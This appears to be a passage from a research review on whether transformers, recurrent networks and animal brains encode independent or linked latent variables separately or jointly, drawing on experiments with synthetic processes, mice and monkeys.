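Shai and colleagues trained transformers on five independent processes to test whether networks learn separate codes when the theorem allows it. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, and the data didn't indicate that a token had parts. The belief about each process varies in two dimensions, so a separate code needs 10 dimensions and a joint code needs 242.

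Before training, it took about 100 components to explain 95% of the variance in activity. After training it took 11, whereas the joint code would need 135. The main transformer was only 120 units wide, so it could not have held the joint code in full. A transformer with 480 units provides better evidence, because it had enough room for the joint code and still settled near the separate one.

A low-dimensional code is not necessarily separate, but here a linear regression also recovered all five beliefs. Together the beliefs have ten degrees of freedom, so they leave little of the 11-dimensional code, which captures 95% of the variance, for an interaction. The remaining 5% could still contain one.

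The researchers also varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, subtracted the average activity for each fixed setting, and pooled the results. If the effect of one process depended on the others, pooling would reveal extra directions. The five processes spanned 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they shared few directions. The two main directions for each process were also nearly perpendicular to those for the others.

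The output format may have made this result more likely. With independent processes, the probability of a token is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A transformer computes a score for each token and passes the scores through a softmax, so each subspace can add its own term to the score. An agent's action scores don't have to be sums of separate terms.

### Breaking the independence

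Shai and colleagues first made the processes depend on one another in a chain, so that the symbols from earlier processes changed how later ones behaved. The tokens revealed these symbols, so the processes remained conditionally independent. The transformer again used about 10 dimensions. So a transformer can represent variables separately even when they are correlated.

They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which breaks the condition. Suppose each of two processes is equally likely to be in state 1 or 2, a genuine token reveals both states, and half of all tokens are random. After a token that indicates state 1 for both, the probability that both are in state 1 is

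$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

Each process alone is in state 1 with probability 0.75, and 0.75² is only 0.5625. The beliefs are now linked because the token is informative about either both processes or neither.

The trained transformers used only slightly more dimensions than without noise when up to 5% of tokens were replaced, and increasingly many when 10% or more were. At every noise level, activity collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps before expanding. Even with half the tokens replaced, the final code was closer to the prediction for a separate code than to the prediction for a joint one.

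Shai and colleagues interpret the early collapse as a built-in preference for separate codes. The collapse could also reflect a more general tendency of networks to first learn whatever reduces error most. Tracking each process on its own probably brings most of the improvement in prediction, and tracking the links between processes brings the rest. Training on data in which the links matter more than the individual processes would help distinguish the two explanations.

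### What carries over to recurrent networks

Shai and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to predict tokens from the five independent processes. A simple recurrent network with 32 units per layer closely matched the transformers, with 10 components explaining about 95% of the variance. With 64 units, it needed about 16 components. An LSTM with 32 units behaved like a simple network about twice its size. All the networks encoded all five beliefs in a linearly decodable form.

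The networks with 32 or 64 units were too small to hold the full joint code. A simple recurrent network with 256 units was large enough, but its activity was still much closer to the prediction for a separate code. The tendency to keep information separate seems to extend to recurrent networks, but more weakly.

The recurrent results cover only independent processes, so they don't show what happens when noise links the beliefs. All these networks learned by predicting the next token, which requires information about every process. An agent trained on reward needs only the information that helps it choose actions and estimate value. Its actions also change what it observes next, whereas the networks in these experiments had no influence on their data.

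### Processes that influence each other

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that act on one another. Each agent has a hidden memory and receives the other's action as its next input. An observer who sees all the actions can still track the two memories separately, because the agents influence each other only through those actions. The mathematics is the same as before, except that the belief about one agent also includes its next action.

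Transformers trained to predict the actions encoded the beliefs about both agents almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the transformer's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. This is evidence that the network uses both beliefs and that an experimenter can change them one at a time, although the edits did not work for every process tested.

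The difference in dimensions between the two codes grows quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the game "telephone", in which each agent passes messages to the next, the separate code needs 8N dimensions for N agents and the joint code needs 9^N − 1. With three, four and five agents, the joint beliefs would have taken 19, 52 and 124 components to explain 95% of the variance. The transformers' component count stayed within one of the count predicted for the separate code, which was 2.5 to 11 times smaller than the joint count.

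Hiding one agent's actions removes this advantage. In another set of processes, the beliefs required 8 dimensions when all actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's were hidden. Transformers that saw every action used 16 components on average, twice the theoretical minimum, and those with hidden actions used 27. The ranges overlapped, but the transformer with hidden actions used more in all ten matched comparisons.

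These were again transformers that took no actions, but the result suggests what to expect from recurrent agents in partially observable environments. If an unseen event affects two hidden variables, the agent's beliefs about them should become linked, and a code that represents the two variables separately would lose information.

### Two landmarks that look the same

Voigts, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2025) give an example of linked beliefs in *Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex*, a study of mice and recurrent networks. They placed mice in a circular arena with two identical landmarks, each visible only from close by, and rewarded them only at the counterclockwise one. After finding one landmark, a mouse could be in either of two places. It could work out which only by reaching the second landmark and taking into account how far and in which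 direction it had travelled.

The researchers trained a recurrent network on a one-dimensional version of the task. The network received its velocity and the position of each landmark it encountered, but not the landmark's identity. Its output had two peaks after the first landmark, one for each possible location, and a single peak after the second landmark. When the researchers supplied the landmark's identity, states representing two possible locations did not emerge.

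Shai and colleagues' condition explains why the landmark's identity matters. After the first landmark, the agent's belief gives equal probability to being at landmark A in one place and being at landmark B in another. A separate code would represent both possible identities and both possible places, but not which identity goes with which place. Once the agent knows the identity, only one place is possible, so a separate code loses nothing.

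However, the experiment does not show that the second network's code was separate. A network that already has the landmark's identity has no second hypothesis to represent, whether its code is conjunctive or separate.

Voigts and colleagues also recorded 50 to 90 neurons at a time in the retrosplenial cortex, a brain region that combines information about landmarks and self-motion. Most neurons carried information about both the mouse's location and the number of landmarks it had seen, which the researchers describe as conjunctive coding. Spatial firing changed after the second landmark, but one measure of this change, the distance between firing maps, would also increase if a neuron fired more at every location. The neurons also shifted from encoding place relative to the landmark towards encoding place in the arena, so the spatial variable itself changed.

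The correlations between pairs of neurons stayed similar across the two phases, with a median agreement of 0.74. A separate code would preserve these correlations, but so would a joint code in which groups of neurons changed their spatial tuning together.

### The cost of activity

Another proposed cause is the energy that activity requires. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, consider units whose activity z cannot be negative and depends linearly on several independent variables. Each variable ranges from −a to a, with variance σ². If M_jk is the weight of variable k in unit j and C is the fixed total variance of the units, the lowest possible average energy for these weights is

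$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = \left(1+\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|$$

The last term is zero only if every unit responds to at most one variable, so pure units use the least energy. A mixed unit needs a higher baseline because its activity must stay above zero even when both variables lower it. With two variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, two pure units have an energy of 2.67, and rotating the code by 45 degrees raises it to 4.67.

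But both versions are separate codes, because a rotation does not create an interaction. The theorem explains why single units might specialise, but it cannot explain why a population code is separate, because it assumes that the variables' effects are additive.

A correction to the paper shows how much depends on this assumption. A second theorem covers units from which a linear readout must reconstruct the observations. The published version did not require the activity to be linear in the variables, and the corrected version gives a counterexample. With u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, four units have the activity

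$$\max(0,u),\quad \max(0,-u),\quad \max(0,v),\quad \max(0,-v)$$

This code uses half the energy of the best linear one, although every unit responds to both variables. The interaction accounts for 20% of its variance. Replacing u and v with e₁ and e₂ would remove the interaction without changing the energy, so energy use does not favour either kind of code here.

In simulations by Whittington and colleagues, small linear networks developed pure units only when they combined nonnegative activity with penalties on both activity and weights. In deeper networks that had to undo a nonlinear distortion of the input, the early layers stayed mixed and the later ones became pure. These networks did not have to compute combinations of the variables.

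### Which combinations occur

By the same energy argument, the range of combinations in training matters. A mixed unit needs a high baseline only if the agent sometimes meets the combination that pushes its activity lowest. Suppose the two variables never take extreme values together, so that |e₁| + |e₂| is at most 1. A pure unit still needs a baseline of 1, but a unit that mixes the variables equally needs only 0.71. Mixing then saves energy, even if the variables are uncorrelated. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* examines this effect.

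Navigation tasks often leave out some combinations of variables. In the towers task, for example, the evidence cannot be extreme near the start of the corridor. Missing combinations can make mixed units more likely, but this argument again concerns linear mixing and gives no reason to expect an interaction.

Whittington and colleagues compared two versions of a simulated environment with objects. Their model learned activity patterns that had to predict the location, any nearby object and the best action, and that changed consistently with each movement. When the objects moved between contexts, two groups of units formed, one for location and one for position relative to objects. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the location units shifted their firing towards the objects.

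This resembles a disagreement between two experiments on grid cells. The cells' firing patterns bent towards rewarded places in the experiment where rodents ran the same routes repeatedly, but not in the other. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the repeated routes tied location to reward. In the model with fixed objects, though, location completely determines position relative to the objects, so the bent patterns are not evidence of an interaction between the two.

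### Outputs that depend on a combination

An interaction is most useful when the correct output depends on two variables together. In the first experiment of Wójcik and colleagues, the combination of colour and shape predicted a reward, and the monkeys' prefrontal neurons came to respond mainly to that combination. The researchers calculated that such a code gives the best performance for the least activity. Feedforward networks that learned the task with a penalty on activity developed the same code, because the penalty favoured the interaction and removed the separate responses to colour and shape.

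The neurons may instead have encoded a single quantity, the expected reward. The second experiment, which added two new colours with the same meanings as the old ones, partly avoids this problem because the researchers analysed activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet predict the reward. At this stage, activity depended on the colour's meaning, but not on whether the colour was new or old, or on the interaction between meaning and novelty.

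During learning, novelty and the interaction became harder to decode, while the colour's meaning stayed as easy to decode as before. At first, a neuron's preference for one meaning among the old colours did not predict its preference among the new ones (r = −0.15). By the end, the two preferences were correlated (r = 0.37). The same brain region thus kept an interaction that predicted reward and reduced one that did not.

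A recurrent agent's hidden state does not always need to encode an interaction between variables, even if the agent's action depends on their combination. A linear policy head needs the interaction to be in the hidden state, but a head with its own hidden layers can combine separate variables. Training otherwise identical agents with each kind of head on a task such as the Rune T-Maze would show how much the head affects the code.

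### Separate first or joint first

The monkeys' neurons in the study by Wójcik and colleagues started with high-dimensional, randomly mixed responses that lost dimensions during learning. The transformers of Shai and colleagues also started with high-dimensional activity, which collapsed from about 100 components to about 10 in only a few hundred training steps. This collapse may correspond to what Wójcik and colleagues observed over weeks. The transformers developed separate codes early and added dimensions later if they needed them, so the two sequences look like opposites if the initial collapse is left out.

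The later expansion in transformers happened because random tokens had linked the beliefs, so extra dimensions improved their predictions. Extra dimensions had no such benefit in the monkeys' task. The transformers also had to predict every part of each token, while the monkeys could ignore features such as the shape's width, which became harder to decode as the monkeys learned.

In the second experiment, the neurons first responded mainly to whether a colour was new. Their responses then became randomly mixed before narrowing to the colour's meaning. Comparing only the first and last sessions would have missed the mixed stage. A recurrent agent could also pass through an intermediate stage, so experimenters should save its hidden states throughout training, starting before the first update.
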